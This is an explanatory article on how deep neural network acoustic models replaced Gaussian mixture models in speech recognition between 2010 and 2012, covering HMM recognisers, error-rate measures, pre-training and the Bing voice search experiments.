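# Word error reductions from early deep neural acoustic models in speech recognition, 2010–2012

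## How did speech recognisers work before 2010, and how are their errors counted?

Automatic speech recognition, the conversion of speech into text by computer, is used in dictation software, voice search, automated telephone lines and the transcription of recordings. From the 1980s to about 2010, nearly every system with a large vocabulary used hidden Markov models to handle the timing of speech and Gaussian mixtures to score the sound itself. Between 2010 and 2012, research groups at Microsoft, Google, IBM and the University of Toronto replaced the Gaussian mixtures with neural networks that had several hidden layers, which reduced errors by between 7% and 33%. The range is wide partly because the tasks differed and partly because some of the older systems had many more refinements than others, so a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which older system it was measured against.

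### One utterance through a recogniser of about 2009

Gales and Young (2007), in *The Application of Hidden Markov Models in Speech Recognition*, illustrate a typical system of the period with the words "Stop that". The system first converts the sound wave into frames, which are short lists of numbers. Each frame summarises a window of sound about 25 milliseconds long, and a new window starts every 10 milliseconds, so neighbouring windows overlap. The numbers are usually mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). To compute them, the system measures the energy in about 20 frequency bands, spaced to approximate the ear's response, takes logarithms, and applies a cosine transform, which smooths the result and removes much of the correlation between the numbers. A related method, perceptual linear prediction (PLP), sometimes does a little better, especially in noise. The system then appends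 how fast each number is changing and how fast that rate is itself changing, which brings the frame to about 40 numbers. If someone takes 0.8 seconds to say "stop that", the result is 80 frames.

A pronunciation dictionary gives each word as a sequence of phones, the basic sounds of a language, of which English has about 40. "Stop that" becomes s, t, oh, p, th, ae, t. Each phone has its own hidden Markov model (HMM), usually a chain of three states that correspond loosely to the start, middle and end of the sound. The seven phones together make a chain of 21 states, and the model assigns the 80 frames to these states in order. At every frame it either stays in its current state or moves to the next, each with some probability, so the same chain can fit slow or fast speech. The states are called hidden because the recording contains only the sound. The HMM assumes that, given the state, each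 frame is independent of every other frame. This is false, because real speech changes smoothly, and the appended rates of change partly compensate for the error.

Each state also needs a rule for scoring how well a frame fits it. In these systems the rule was a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), a weighted sum of bell curves:

b_j(y) = Σ_m c_jm · N(y; μ_jm, Σ_jm)

Here y is the frame and j the state. Each bell curve N has its own centre μ, spread Σ and weight c, and the weights for a state add up to one. Each state needs several bell curves because speakers of different sexes or accents produce the same sound differently, which gives the data several humps. A Cambridge system for English broadcast news, described by Gales and Young, had about 9,000 distinct states with 36 bell curves each on average. That is about 324,000 bell curves over frames of 39 numbers, or about 25 million adjustable values.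 To reduce computation, engineers usually ignored any correlation between the numbers in a frame within each bell curve, which is why the cosine transform mattered.

In *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, a joint review by the four groups that made the switch to deep neural networks, Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) describe a deeper weakness of GMMs. A GMM needs a very large number of bell curves to describe points that lie close to the surface of a sphere, while the right kind of model needs only a few parameters. Hinton and colleagues believed that speech was a similar case, since a fairly small number of underlying parameters governs how people produce it.

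Everything so far is part of the acoustic model, which gives p(Y | w), the probability of the frames Y if the words were w. The language model gives P(w), which measures how likely people are to put those words together. In this period it was typically an N-gram model, in which the probability of each word depends on the one to three words before it. These probabilities are estimated mostly by counting. The probability of "corner" after "on the" is the number of times "on the corner" occurs in a large body of text, divided by the number of times "on the" occurs, with corrections for rare or absent sequences. Text is much easier to obtain than transcribed speech. The Cambridge system had 1.4 billion words of text and roughly 1,340 hours of audio, of which only 144 hours had careful transcripts.

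The recogniser outputs the word sequence that makes the product of the two probabilities as large as possible:

ŵ = argmax_w p(Y | w) · P(w)

By Bayes' rule, the probability of the words given the sound, P(w | Y), equals p(Y | w) · P(w) / p(Y). Because p(Y) is the same for every candidate, it can be left out when comparing them.

In practice, engineers add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities, and they weight the language model's logarithm by a constant, typically between 8 and 20, that they find by trial. They need the weight in large part because the independence assumption is false. Treating 80 overlapping, correlated frames as 80 separate pieces of evidence exaggerates acoustic differences. For example, "stopped at" and "stop that" differ by a single phone. Suppose their acoustic log-probabilities are −2,100 and −2,115, and their language model log-probabilities are −11 and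 −9. Without the weight, the totals are −2,111 and −2,124, so "stopped at" scores higher. With a weight of 12, the totals are −2,232 and −2,223, so "stop that" scores higher.

Nobody can score every word sequence in turn. With the Cambridge system's vocabulary of 59,000 words there are about 3.5 billion two-word sequences alone. The Viterbi algorithm gets round this by moving through the frames one at a time and keeping, for each state, only the best path that reaches it:

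φ_j(t) = max_i [ φ_i(t−1) · a_ij ] · b_j(y_t)

Here a_ij is the probability of moving from state i to state j. What happens after frame t depends only on the state at t, so the algorithm can keep just the most probable path into each state and drop the rest. Real decoders also drop paths that are much less probable than the best one at that frame. At the last frame, the decoder traces the most probable path back and reads off its words. It can also output a lattice, a compact network of the most likely alternatives, which a slower and better model can then rescore.

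### What a strong system added

The vowels in "mood" and "cool" share a dictionary symbol but sound quite different because of the neighbouring consonants. Recognisers therefore modelled each phone together with its left and right neighbours, a unit called a triphone. Forty phones give 64,000 possible triphones, far too many to train separately, so engineers pooled states that behave alike, using a decision tree whose branches test the context (for instance, whether the next sound is a nasal). Each pooled state is called a senone, or tied triphone state, and large systems had between 1,000 and 10,000 of them. A system with one model per phone, whatever the context, is called context-independent, or monophone.

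A GMM can be trained without knowing which state produced each frame, because the standard method, expectation-maximisation (EM), uses the probability of each possibility. The neural-network classifiers that later replaced GMMs need a label for every frame, and labelling hundreds of hours of speech by hand at 100 frames a second is impractical. Engineers instead produce the labels by forced alignment. They take an existing recogniser and the correct transcript, build the chain of states that the transcript allows, and run the Viterbi search over that chain alone to find which state each frame belongs to. The labels can be no better than the recogniser used to produce them, and the early deep networks were trained on labels from GMM systems.

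Ordinary GMM training makes the recorded frames as probable as possible given the correct words. It pays no attention to whether some wrong sentence scores even higher. Discriminative training does, by adjusting the GMMs further to favour the correct transcript over its rivals. Under the maximum mutual information criterion (MMI), engineers maximise the average over all training utterances of

log [ p(Y | w_ref) · P(w_ref) / Σ_w p(Y | w) · P(w) ]

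where w_ref is the correct transcript and the sum runs over all possible word sequences. The fraction rises when the correct sentence gains probability and also when its competitors lose it. Minimum phone error training (MPE) weights each competitor by how many phones it gets wrong, and boosted MMI (BMMI) is a later variant of MMI. Engineers can apply the same criteria to the input features as well as to the bell curves. The price is computation: the sum over rivals amounts to recognising the entire training set, which is why lattices of likely rivals stand in for it.

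Speaker adaptation reduces the mismatch between the voices in the training data and the voice on the recording. Vocal tract length normalisation (VTLN) stretches or squeezes the frequency axis to offset differences in the length of speakers' vocal tracts. Maximum likelihood linear regression (MLLR) moves the centres of the bell curves by replacing each mean μ with Aμ + b, where A and b are estimated from a small sample of the speaker's speech. A constrained form, CMLLR or fMLLR, transforms the frames instead of the model. There is usually no transcript of the new speaker, so the system recognises the speech once, treats its own output as the transcript, estimates A and b, and recognises the speech again, sometimes for several rounds. This suits long recordings much better than call centres, where unknown callers speak for only a few seconds (Chang, 2011, *Speech Recognition Leaps Forward*,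 Microsoft Research). Systems that skip adaptation are called speaker-independent.

### Counting the errors

The standard measure is the word error rate (WER). A scoring program lines up the recogniser's output with a human reference transcript so as to need the fewest corrections, and counts three kinds of error. In the formula that NIST's *ASR Metrics* sets out (NIST is the US standards institute, which ran many of the field's public evaluations),

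WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of substituted words, D the number of deleted words, I the number of inserted words, and N the number of words in the reference. Take an invented reference of ten words, "please call the pharmacy on the corner before it closes", and the output "please call a pharmacy on corner before it all closes". "A" has replaced "the", the second "the" is missing, and "all" is extra. The word error rate is (1 + 1 + 1) / 10, or 30%, even though eight of the ten words came out right. Because insertions count, the rate can exceed 100%.

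This formula gives every word the same weight, so dropping "the" adds as much to the error rate as recognising "pharmacy" as "farm". *A text-to-text Alignment Algorithm* (2025) criticises the fact that common words with little meaning often drive the gains on benchmarks, while errors on names and rare terms go unnoticed. The rate also depends heavily on the material. *Speech Recognition*, a handbook chapter, gives 5–10% as typical for dictated newspaper text and higher rates for conversation. Even within broadcast news, the best version of the Cambridge system scored 10.3% on one test set and 14.8% on another with more background noise, music and non-native speakers. A word error rate is therefore informative mainly when compared with another rate on the same test. Zero is not always the right benchmark either, since human-made closed captions in one NIST collection had a word error rate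 of 10.3%.

Sentence error rate is a cruder measure. It is the share of utterances with at least one mistake, however many each has, and sentence accuracy is 100% minus that share. In a sample from *The NIST Scoring Report*, 241 of 12,547 utterances contained an error, a sentence error rate of 1.9%, while the word error rate for the same output was 0.6%. Those utterances averaged only about three words. The gap would normally be wider for longer utterances, because each extra word is another chance for an error. Results in the two measures are therefore not directly comparable.

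Reductions in error come in two forms as well. An absolute reduction is the difference in percentage points, and a relative reduction is that difference as a share of the earlier error. In these invented cases the relative figure is the same each time:

| Error before | Error after | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 8 points | 20% |
| 20% | 16% | 4 points | 20% |
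| 5% | 4% | 1 point | 20% |

Speech researchers mostly quote the relative figure, which makes it easier to compare progress on hard and easy tasks but also makes the choice of "before" matter a great deal. An IBM recogniser for broadcast news, whose results Hinton and colleagues reproduce, gives a sense of how much. Its builders added refinements to the same GMM system one at a time, with 50 hours of training speech and again with 430. The word error rates were:

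| Stage of the GMM system | 50 hours | 430 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker-adapted features | 24.8% | 20.2% |
| + discriminative training of the features | 20.7% | 17.7% |
| + discriminative training of the model | 19.6% | 16.5% |
| + MLLR adaptation | 18.8% | 16.0% |

On 50 hours of speech, the last three steps removed 24% of the errors without changing the type of model. A new acoustic model that made 24% fewer errors than the system in the top row would only have matched the system in the bottom row.

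### Neural networks before the deep ones

Around 1990, Bourlard, Morgan and Wooters were already combining neural networks with HMMs in *Connectionist Approaches to the Use of Markov Models for Speech Recognition*. They argued that a network learns directly to tell sounds apart, can take in several neighbouring frames at once, and does not need to assume that the data follow a particular distribution. Their approach kept the HMM but used the network instead of the GMM to score frames against states. Researchers call this a hybrid system.

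A network trained to classify frames outputs the probability of a state given the sound, and the HMM needs the reverse, the probability of the sound given the state. Bayes' rule supplies the conversion:

p(x | q) / p(x) = P(q | x) / P(q)

Here x is the acoustic input and q is the state. The recogniser divides each network output by how often that state occurs in the training data. The remaining factor, p(x), is the same for all states, so it does not affect the search. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network gives silence a probability of 0.4 and "th" a probability of 0.1, and that silence makes up 20% of the training frames and "th" 1%. Silence has the higher probability only because it is more common, and after the division it scores 2 while "th" scores 10.

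Renals, Morgan and colleagues (1994), in *Connectionist Probability Estimators in HMM Speech Recognition*, tested a hybrid on Resource Management, a US defence-research task with a vocabulary of 991 words and 3,990 training sentences. Their network took nine frames of 26 numbers each, passed them through one hidden layer of about 1,000 units, and classified them into 69 phone classes. It had over 300,000 weights, and training took a day or two on a purpose-built 16-processor machine. An existing recogniser supplied the labels by forced alignment. On one test set, a context-independent GMM system had a word error rate of 11.0%, and replacing its mixtures with the network reduced this to 5.8%. The full context-dependent GMM system, which had 35 times as many parameters as the network, reached 3.8%. A weighted combination of the two systems' scores did best, at 3.2%.

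The network easily beat an equally simple GMM system but lost to a fully developed one, a pattern that largely held for the next fifteen years. In *Context Dependent Connectionist Probability Estimation*, Franco and colleagues (1994) used a context-dependent hybrid to cut word errors on the same task by an average of 28% compared with their earlier context-independent hybrid. Networks did less well on larger tasks. In a university lecture, *Neural Networks for Acoustic Modelling part 1*, Renals (2018) recalls a 1998 broadcast-news evaluation in which a system built from several networks had a word error rate of 20.8%, compared with 13.5% for the best GMM system.

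Around 1999 researchers began using networks to supply extra features to GMM systems. Ellis, Hermansky and Sharma (2000), in *Tandem connectionist feature extraction for conventional HMM systems*, fed a network's outputs, after some reshaping, into an ordinary GMM recogniser. On spoken digits with added noise, this "tandem" system made 64.5% as many errors as the GMM baseline, averaged over noise conditions, while a plain hybrid made 84.6% as many. The baseline was simple, with a small model for each digit. Ellis (2001), in *Tandem investigations*, moved to noisy spontaneous speech with a vocabulary of about 5,000 words. Tandem features helped context-independent systems a lot, but Ellis wrote on a slide that the differences "evaporate" once the GMM system has context-dependent states and MLLR. Ellis also called the comparison "not quite fair". A later version took the features from a deliberately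 narrow middle layer of the network, called the bottleneck. By 2010 many of the best GMM systems used network features of some kind, so "GMM system" did not always mean a system without neural networks.

The GMM stayed in use as much for engineering reasons as for accuracy. The EM update for the centre of a bell curve is a weighted average of frames, so a hundred computers can each add up their share of the speech, pool the totals, and get exactly the result one computer would. Network training is much harder to divide up because it changes the weights after every small batch, and each change starts from the weights the previous batch left. Dahl, Yu and colleagues (2012), in *Context-Dependent Pre-Trained Deep Neural Networks for Large-Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, attribute the GMM's two decades of dominance partly to this advantage in scale and to the relative ease of adapting a GMM to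 a new speaker or environment. Adaptation is easier because a bell curve's centre has a clear meaning and one can shift it, whereas no single weight in a network corresponds to a speaker's voice.

Discriminative training then removed one of the neural network's original advantages by letting GMMs also learn to separate right answers from wrong ones. Dong Yu of Microsoft Research told Chang in a 2011 interview that commercial recognisers did not use neural networks because, after discriminative training was invented, context-dependent GMM systems outperformed them on large vocabularies. Hinton and colleagues put more weight on the fact that hardware and learning algorithms were inadequate for training many hidden layers on large amounts of speech, while networks with one hidden layer did not improve enough to challenge GMMs. The two accounts are compatible, but they leave open how well a hybrid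 could have performed. Dahl and colleagues observe that most of the early work used only context-independent or rudimentary context-dependent phones and small or medium vocabularies.

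## What was the deep neural acoustic model, and how was it trained?

Like the hybrids of the early 1990s, the deep neural acoustic model used a neural network to score each frame of sound and a hidden Markov model to handle the timing. Dahl, Yu and colleagues (2011), in *Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition with Context-Dependent DBN-HMMs*, list two departures from the earlier context-dependent hybrids. Their network had more hidden layers, and they used a separate procedure, pre-training, to set its starting weights so that it could be trained. It also had one output for every senone, whereas the older hybrids estimated the probability of a phone and the probability of a broad class of context given that phone, then multiplied the two. Almost everything else, including the senones, came from the GMM system that the researchers were trying to beat.

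### The network

To score one frame, the network takes in 11 frames: the frame itself, the five before it and the five after. This window spans a little over a tenth of a second, roughly the length of a phone. Each frame holds 39 numbers, so the input has 429. Engineers first rescale each of the 39 to have a mean of zero and a variance of one over the whole training set. Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton, in *Acoustic Modeling using Deep Belief Networks*, compared windows of 7 to 37 frames on a small set of read sentences. Windows of 11, 17 and 27 frames worked best, and those of 7 and 37 were clearly worse. A window of 7 frames leaves out useful context, and they suspected that one of 37 mostly adds sound that has little to do with the middle frame.

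The 429 numbers feed a first hidden layer, usually of 2,048 units, which feeds a second layer of the same size, and so on for five to seven layers. Every unit connects to every unit in the layer below. In the notation of Hinton and colleagues, hidden unit j computes

x_j = b_j + Σ_i y_i · w_ij

y_j = 1 / (1 + e^(−x_j))

Here y_i is the output of unit i in the layer below, w_ij is the weight on the connection from unit i to unit j, and b_j is a constant called the bias. The second line is the logistic function, which maps any total to a value between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88 and a total of −2 gives 0.12. Without this nonlinear function, a stack of layers could do no more than one layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

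The output layer has one unit per senone. Its units use the softmax function, which turns their totals into probabilities that add up to one:

p_j = exp(x_j) / Σ_k exp(x_k)

With only three senones and totals of 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities would be 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 (they add to slightly more than one because of rounding). The measure of error during training is the cross-entropy

C = −Σ_j d_j · log p_j

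where d_j is 1 for the senone that the forced alignment assigned to the frame and 0 for all the others. Only one term survives, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the labelled senone. In the three-senone example it is 0.14 if the label is the first senone, 2.14 if it is the second and 4.14 if it is the third.

Training lowers this loss in small steps. At the output layer, the derivative of the loss with respect to each total x_j is simply p_j − d_j. If the second senone was the right one, that gives 0.87, −0.88 and 0.02, so the next step will lower the first total and raise the second. Backpropagation uses the chain rule to carry these derivatives down through the layers until there is one for every weight. The training program averages them over a minibatch of frames (256 in the Microsoft work) and changes each weight by

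Δw(t) = α · Δw(t−1) − ε · ∂C/∂w

The learning rate ε sets the step size. The momentum α, typically 0.9, keeps most of the previous change, which damps oscillation between minibatches.

Mohamed and colleagues give an arithmetical reason to expect this kind of model to do better than a GMM. Suppose the low frequencies of a frame can show any of 20 patterns and the high frequencies, independently, any of 30. A GMM treats each frame as generated by a single bell curve, so it needs one for each combination, or 600 in all. A model in which several units can be active at once, as in a hidden layer of logistic units, needs only 20 + 30 = 50 units. A GMM whose bell curves ignore correlations also gains little from a wide window, because neighbouring frames are strongly correlated, whereas a network can use all 11 frames as they are.

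### Counting the weights

The best-known of the early networks is the one that Microsoft built for Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations. It had seven hidden layers of 2,048 units and 9,304 senone outputs, and its size follows from multiplying the layers together:

| Connections | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input to first hidden layer | 429 × 2,048 | 0.9 million |
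| Between the seven hidden layers | 6 × 2,048 × 2,048 | 25.2 million |
| Last hidden layer to outputs | 2,048 × 9,304 | 19.1 million |
| Total | | 45.1 million |

The biases add only about 24,000 more. The GMM system on the same task had 40 bell curves for each of the same 9,304 senones. Each bell curve needs 39 values for its centre, 39 for its spread and one for its weight in the mixture, so the system had 9,304 × 40 × 79, or 29.4 million, adjustable values. The network was only about one and a half times as large.

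The Switchboard training set has 309 hours of speech, or about 111 million frames. The Gaussian mixture model divides these frames among 372,160 bell curves, an average of around 300 each. In the neural network, every frame helps to adjust a large part of the 45 million weights.

The gap in size was much wider on the earlier Bing voice search task. That network had five hidden layers, 761 outputs and 19.2 million weights, while a GMM system with 24 Gaussians per senone had about 1.4 million parameters. The GMM system was not simply too small. Dahl and colleagues tuned its number of senones and the way they added Gaussians on separate development data, and with only 24 hours of training speech, a larger GMM would have had very few frames for each Gaussian. The network could still use over ten times as many parameters on the same 24 hours without its performance collapsing, which is part of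 why the early results are interesting.

### From probabilities to HMM scores

The deep networks turned their outputs into HMM scores in the same way as the older hybrids, by dividing each output by the state's prior, which is the share of training frames that carry its label. In logarithms, the score of senone q for the window of sound x_t is

log p(q | x_t) − log p(q)

The decoder adds up these scores along each path through the states.

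With invented figures, suppose the silence state makes up 40% of the training frames and one senone of "f" makes up 1%. One frame comes from a clear pause and another from the faint "f" at the end of "roof". Other senones share the remaining probability.

| | Silence | "f" |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Network output in the pause | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Output divided by prior | 2.4 | 1.0 |
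| Network output in the faint "f" | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Output divided by prior | 1.5 | 30 |

In the pause, silence scores higher both before and after the division. In the faint "f", silence scores twice as high as "f" before the division, but "f" scores twenty times as high as silence after it. These ratios multiply from frame to frame. If the "f" lasts for six similar frames, the raw outputs favour silence by a factor of 64, and a decoder that used them would tend to drop the consonant. The divided scores favour "f" by a factor of 64 million. The division is justified because the HMM and the language model already include probabilities for which states come next, so using the raw outputs would count how common silence is twice.

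How much the division matters depends on the recordings. Dahl and colleagues found it very important when the training utterances contained long silences. Their voice search clips averaged 2.7 seconds for about two words, so much of each clip was probably not speech. The division made no difference for Mohamed and colleagues, who worked with read sentences.

### The training recipe

Dahl and colleagues set out their procedure as an algorithm. Slightly condensed, it runs as follows:

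1. Train the best GMM system available, including the decision tree that determines which triphone states share a senone.
2. Number the senones from 0, and record the number for every state of every triphone. The second state of "ah" between "b" and "t" might be senone 412, for example.
3. Build a DNN-HMM by copying the triphones, the senones and the transition probabilities from the GMM system.
4. Pre-train the hidden layers of the network one at a time, from the bottom up, without labels.
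5. Use the GMM system and the correct transcripts to align the training speech, so that every frame has a senone number.
6. Fine-tune the whole network by backpropagation to predict those numbers.
7. Estimate each senone's prior by dividing the number of frames with its label by the total number of frames.
8. Re-estimate the transition probabilities with the new network in place.
9. Measure accuracy on the development data. If it has improved, align the training speech again with the new DNN-HMM and go back to step 6. Otherwise stop.

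For voice search, Dahl and colleagues ran 12 passes of fine-tuning over the 24 hours of speech, with a learning rate of 0.08 for the first six and 0.002 for the last six. Twenty-four hours is about 8.6 million frames, or nearly 34,000 minibatches, so the 12 passes updated every weight about 400,000 times. They used a single graphics processor, which in their setup was about 30 times as fast as an ordinary processor alone.

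The GMM system defines the senones that the network must predict and supplies the first set of labels. Labels from an MPE-trained GMM system led to slightly higher network accuracy than labels from one with ordinary training. Once the network was more accurate than the GMM system, its own alignment made better labels. The loop in step 9 uses these labels for a second round of fine-tuning, which raised sentence accuracy on the test set from 69.0% to 69.6% while keeping the GMM system's senones.

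Re-estimating the transition probabilities improved accuracy only slightly, but it meant the engineers no longer had to tune the weight on the acoustic score. With the transitions borrowed from the GMM system, the decoder had worked best when they multiplied that score by 2.

Keeping the old senones also made the model easy to adopt. Dahl and colleagues added it to HTK, a widely used software toolkit for HMM recognisers. They listed each senone in the model file as a fake GMM with a single bell curve, whose first value was the senone's number. When the decoder needed that senone's score, it looked up the corresponding entry in the network's output. The search through words and states needed no redesign.

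A remaining weakness was that cross-entropy scores each frame separately, although users care whether the whole sentence is right. Discriminative training had addressed this problem in GMM systems years earlier, and Dahl and colleagues expected that a whole-sequence criterion would improve their networks too.

### Pre-training

Hinton and colleagues describe two problems with training a deep network from random weights. Unless the initial weights are scaled carefully, the derivatives computed by backpropagation have very different sizes in different layers. The network may also overfit, learning accidental patterns in the training set that do not recur in new speech. Overfitting was a real risk for the Bing network, which had more than two weights for every labelled frame.

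Pre-training gives each layer a starting point by fitting it to the sound alone. The tool is the restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), a model with one layer of visible units v, which hold the data, and one layer of hidden units h. Connections run only between the two layers. In the simplest version every unit is either on (1) or off (0), and each combination of states has an energy:

E(v, h) = −Σ_i a_i v_i − Σ_j b_j h_j − Σ_ij v_i h_j w_ij

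p(v, h) = e^(−E(v, h)) / Z

The a's and b's are biases, and Z is the sum of e^(−E) over all possible combinations, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Low energy means high probability. Now take two combinations that differ only in hidden unit j. Switching the unit on lowers the energy by b_j + Σ_i v_i w_ij, so the odds of "on" against "off" are e raised to that number. Converting odds to a probability gives

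p(h_j = 1 | v) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b_j + Σ_i v_i w_ij)))

Hidden units in the ordinary network use this formula, so engineers can copy a trained RBM's weights directly into that network.

To make the training data more probable under the RBM, each weight should change by

Δw_ij = ε · ( ⟨v_i h_j⟩_data − ⟨v_i h_j⟩_model )

The first term is how often units i and j are on together when the visible units hold real data. The second is how often this happens when the model generates patterns by itself. The time needed to compute the second term exactly grows exponentially with the number of units, so exact computation is infeasible for layers of this size.

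One-step contrastive divergence approximates the second term with less computation. The program sets the visible units to a training example, computes each hidden unit's probability of being on, and randomly switches it on with that probability. It uses these hidden states to reconstruct the example, then computes the hidden units again from the reconstruction. The frequencies in the reconstructions replace the second term. If two units are on together in 60% of the examples and 50% of the reconstructions, the weight between them grows by 0.1 times the learning rate. The weights stop changing when the frequencies in the reconstructions match those in the data. Hinton and colleagues call this a crude approximation to the true gradient, but they found little value in a more accurate one for pre-training.

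Speech frames consist of real numbers, so the bottom RBM has Gaussian visible units with a variance of one. During reconstruction, the program sets each visible unit to its mean without adding random noise. After training this RBM, the program passes all the speech through it and uses the resulting hidden probabilities as data for the next RBM, repeating the process up the stack. Dahl and colleagues made 50 passes over the data for the first layer and 20 for each later one. They then added a softmax layer with random weights on top and began fine-tuning.

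The full stack of RBMs forms a generative model called a deep belief network (DBN). Fine-tuning discards the generative part and leaves an ordinary feed-forward network. Many papers of the time still called the result a DBN, which Dahl and colleagues describe as a standard "abuse of terminology".

Mohamed and colleagues argue that learning to model the sound first helps the network tell senones apart, because the sound contains more information than the labels. A label that identifies one of 183 states carries at most 7.5 bits per frame, and one that identifies one of 9,304 senones carries at most about 13. The window of sound has far more structure, so it can constrain many more weights before the model overfits. Fine-tuning then only has to adjust features the network has already learned.

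Mohamed and colleagues state that the argument assumes the labels relate more closely to the underlying causes of the sound than to individual input values. In their artificial counterexample, the label depends on whether two particular inputs, each reduced to 0 or 1, have an odd or even sum, and pre-training would almost certainly lose that information. They considered speech to be the opposite case, because the sound a speaker intends to make is one of the causes of the recording.

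Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013), in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition and Related Applications*, later concluded that when there is plenty of labelled speech, the main effect of pre-training is to give the starting weights about the right scale, and that simpler methods can do the same. They also admitted that the original recipe rested on "a lot of intuitive guesses", because training was too slow to test each choice separately.

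### From TIMIT to Microsoft

Hinton and two co-authors published the layer-by-layer method in 2006, and researchers had used it on handwritten characters and images before anyone at Toronto tried it on speech. The first speech tests used TIMIT, a small collection of read sentences. The task is to output the sequence of phones rather than words, so results are measured by phone error rate, the equivalent of word error rate. The training data came from 462 speakers, and the standard test has 192 sentences from 24 others. The network had 183 outputs, one for each of three states in each of 61 phones, and these states did not depend on the neighbouring phones.

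In the first paper, Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton, in *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition*, reported an error rate of 23.0%, against 24.4% for the best earlier result they listed. They presented it at a workshop in 2009, and further work brought the figure down:

| System | Phone error rate on TIMIT |
|---|---|
| Best earlier result in the 2009 comparison | 24.4% |
| First deep network, 2009 | 23.0% |
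| Six-layer network, MFCC inputs | 22.4% |
| Triphone GMM system with BMMI training | 21.7% |
| Eight-layer network, filter-bank inputs | 20.7% |

Filter-bank inputs are the energies in 40 frequency bands before the cosine transform that produces MFCCs. A network can handle correlated inputs, so it does not need that transform, and Mohamed and colleagues got their best result without it. With the same kind of input as most GMM systems, the network did slightly worse than the best discriminatively trained GMM system, although that system used triphones and the network did not. The exact margin is uncertain because Hinton and colleagues give the GMM system's error rate as 21.7%, while the Toronto group's own preprint lists what appears to be the same result as 22.7%. With filter-bank inputs, the network's error rate was one or two points lower than the GMM system's, depending on which figure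 is correct. A richer kind of first layer, which the Toronto group introduced in *Phone Recognition with the Mean-Covariance Restricted Boltzmann Machine*, lowered the error rate slightly further, to 20.5%.

These were small gains on a small test, and Hinton and colleagues warn that improvements on TIMIT do not always carry over to large vocabularies. Li Deng and others at Microsoft had built one of the strongest earlier TIMIT systems, the hidden trajectory model, which describes how the resonances of the vocal tract move over time and had an error rate of 24.8%. According to Deng and colleagues, an analysis at Microsoft Research found that the neural networks made very different errors from this model, which partly explains Microsoft's interest and encouraged further work on the networks.

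The two groups were already in close contact. Deng and Dong Yu of Microsoft had organised the 2009 workshop with Hinton, and a gift from Microsoft Research helped to pay for the Toronto work. Researchers from both groups tried training the networks on whole sequences in *Investigation of Full-Sequence Training of Deep Belief Networks for Speech Recognition* (Mohamed, Yu and Deng, 2010). Hinton and colleagues put the gain from such training on TIMIT at about 5% relative to frame-by-frame training.

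In June 2010 George Dahl, a Toronto doctoral student who had worked on the TIMIT networks, began an internship at Microsoft Research in Redmond. The aim was to move from recognizing phones to recognizing speech with a large vocabulary. According to Chang, the decisive step came when Yu, after discussions with Deng and Alex Acero, proposed that the network predict senones directly. Yu remembers "an amazing moment" when accuracy on voice search suddenly jumped. The group submitted its journal paper on 8 September 2010.

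That October, Yu presented the work to colleagues at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing and said the next obstacle was spreading the training over many machines. Frank Seide, who ran a speech group there, joined the project. Seide told Chang that researchers had commonly assumed a neural network could not accurately model hundreds or thousands of senones. Gang Li, an engineer in Beijing, helped apply the new model and its training program to Switchboard, which had more than ten times as much training speech as the voice search experiments. Seide, Li and Yu kept the voice search recipe unchanged. *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) describes the model as a combination of the classic hybrid, tied triphone states and deep-belief-network pre-training.

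## What did the Bing mobile voice search test measure?

The first test of the new acoustic model on a large vocabulary used searches that people had spoken into their phones. Bing mobile voice search, earlier called Live Search for mobile, worked across the United States. When Microsoft collected the recordings in 2008, the service could look up only businesses and places, so typical queries were "Denny's restaurant" and "oak ridge church". Dahl and colleagues trained several GMM systems and a five-layer network on the same 24 hours of queries, then measured the percentage of later queries that each system transcribed without a mistake. The best GMM system got 63.8% right and the network got 69.6%, a 16% reduction in sentence errors. Later writers often leave out the word "sentence" and call it an "error reduction".

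### The recordings

The queries averaged only 2.1 words, but they were hard to recognise. People spoke them with music playing or other people talking nearby. Speakers had many accents, pronounced words carelessly, hesitated, repeated themselves and broke off. The recordings were sampled 8,000 times a second, which leaves out all sound above 4,000 hertz, and compressed with GSM, the kind of compression mobile phone calls used.

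Dahl and colleagues split the data by date. Every training query came before every development query, and every development query came before every test query. This kept the three sets from overlapping and imitated the situation of a real product, whose engineers can train only on what people have already said. The sizes, from their conference paper, were:

| Set | Utterances | Hours | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
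| Training | 32,057 | 24 | Fitting the models |
| Development | 8,777 | 6.5 | Choosing settings |
| Test | 12,758 | 9.5 | Final scores |

The 24 hours of speech were a subset of a Microsoft training set of about 2,100 hours and 3 million utterances. Dahl and colleagues used the small set because it let them run more experiments. Even with 24 hours, the best network took about four days to train.

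The vocabulary had 65,000 words, with pronunciations from a public dictionary made at Carnegie Mellon University. The trigram language model was trained partly on logs of earlier queries. Its perplexity was 117, so predicting the next word was on average about as hard as choosing among 117 equally likely words. The GMM systems and the network used the same training speech, dictionary and language model, so the difference between their scores comes from the acoustic model.

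### Why the score counts whole queries

Dahl and colleagues used sentence accuracy partly to compare their results with those of an earlier Microsoft system, which Zweig and Nguyen (2009) had scored on the same task by sentence error rate in *A Segmental CRF Approach to Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition*. They also chose it because users want to find the business in as few attempts as possible and usually repeat the whole query if the recogniser gets one word wrong.

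Spelling was a third problem. The transcripts contained both "Walmart" and "Wal-mart", and "7-eleven" also appeared as "7 eleven" and "seven-eleven". A word-by-word count would treat many of these differences as recognition errors, so Dahl and colleagues joined the words of each query and removed hyphens and apostrophes before scoring. "Wal-mart" then matches "Walmart", and "7-eleven" matches "7 eleven", but "seven-eleven" still does not match the other two spellings.

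Sentence scoring does not count partial improvements. Suppose someone says "oak ridge church" and the old system outputs "oak bridge search", while a new one outputs "oak bridge church". The number of wrong words falls from two to one, but the query counts as one error both times. However, correcting the only wrong word in a long query removes a whole sentence error.

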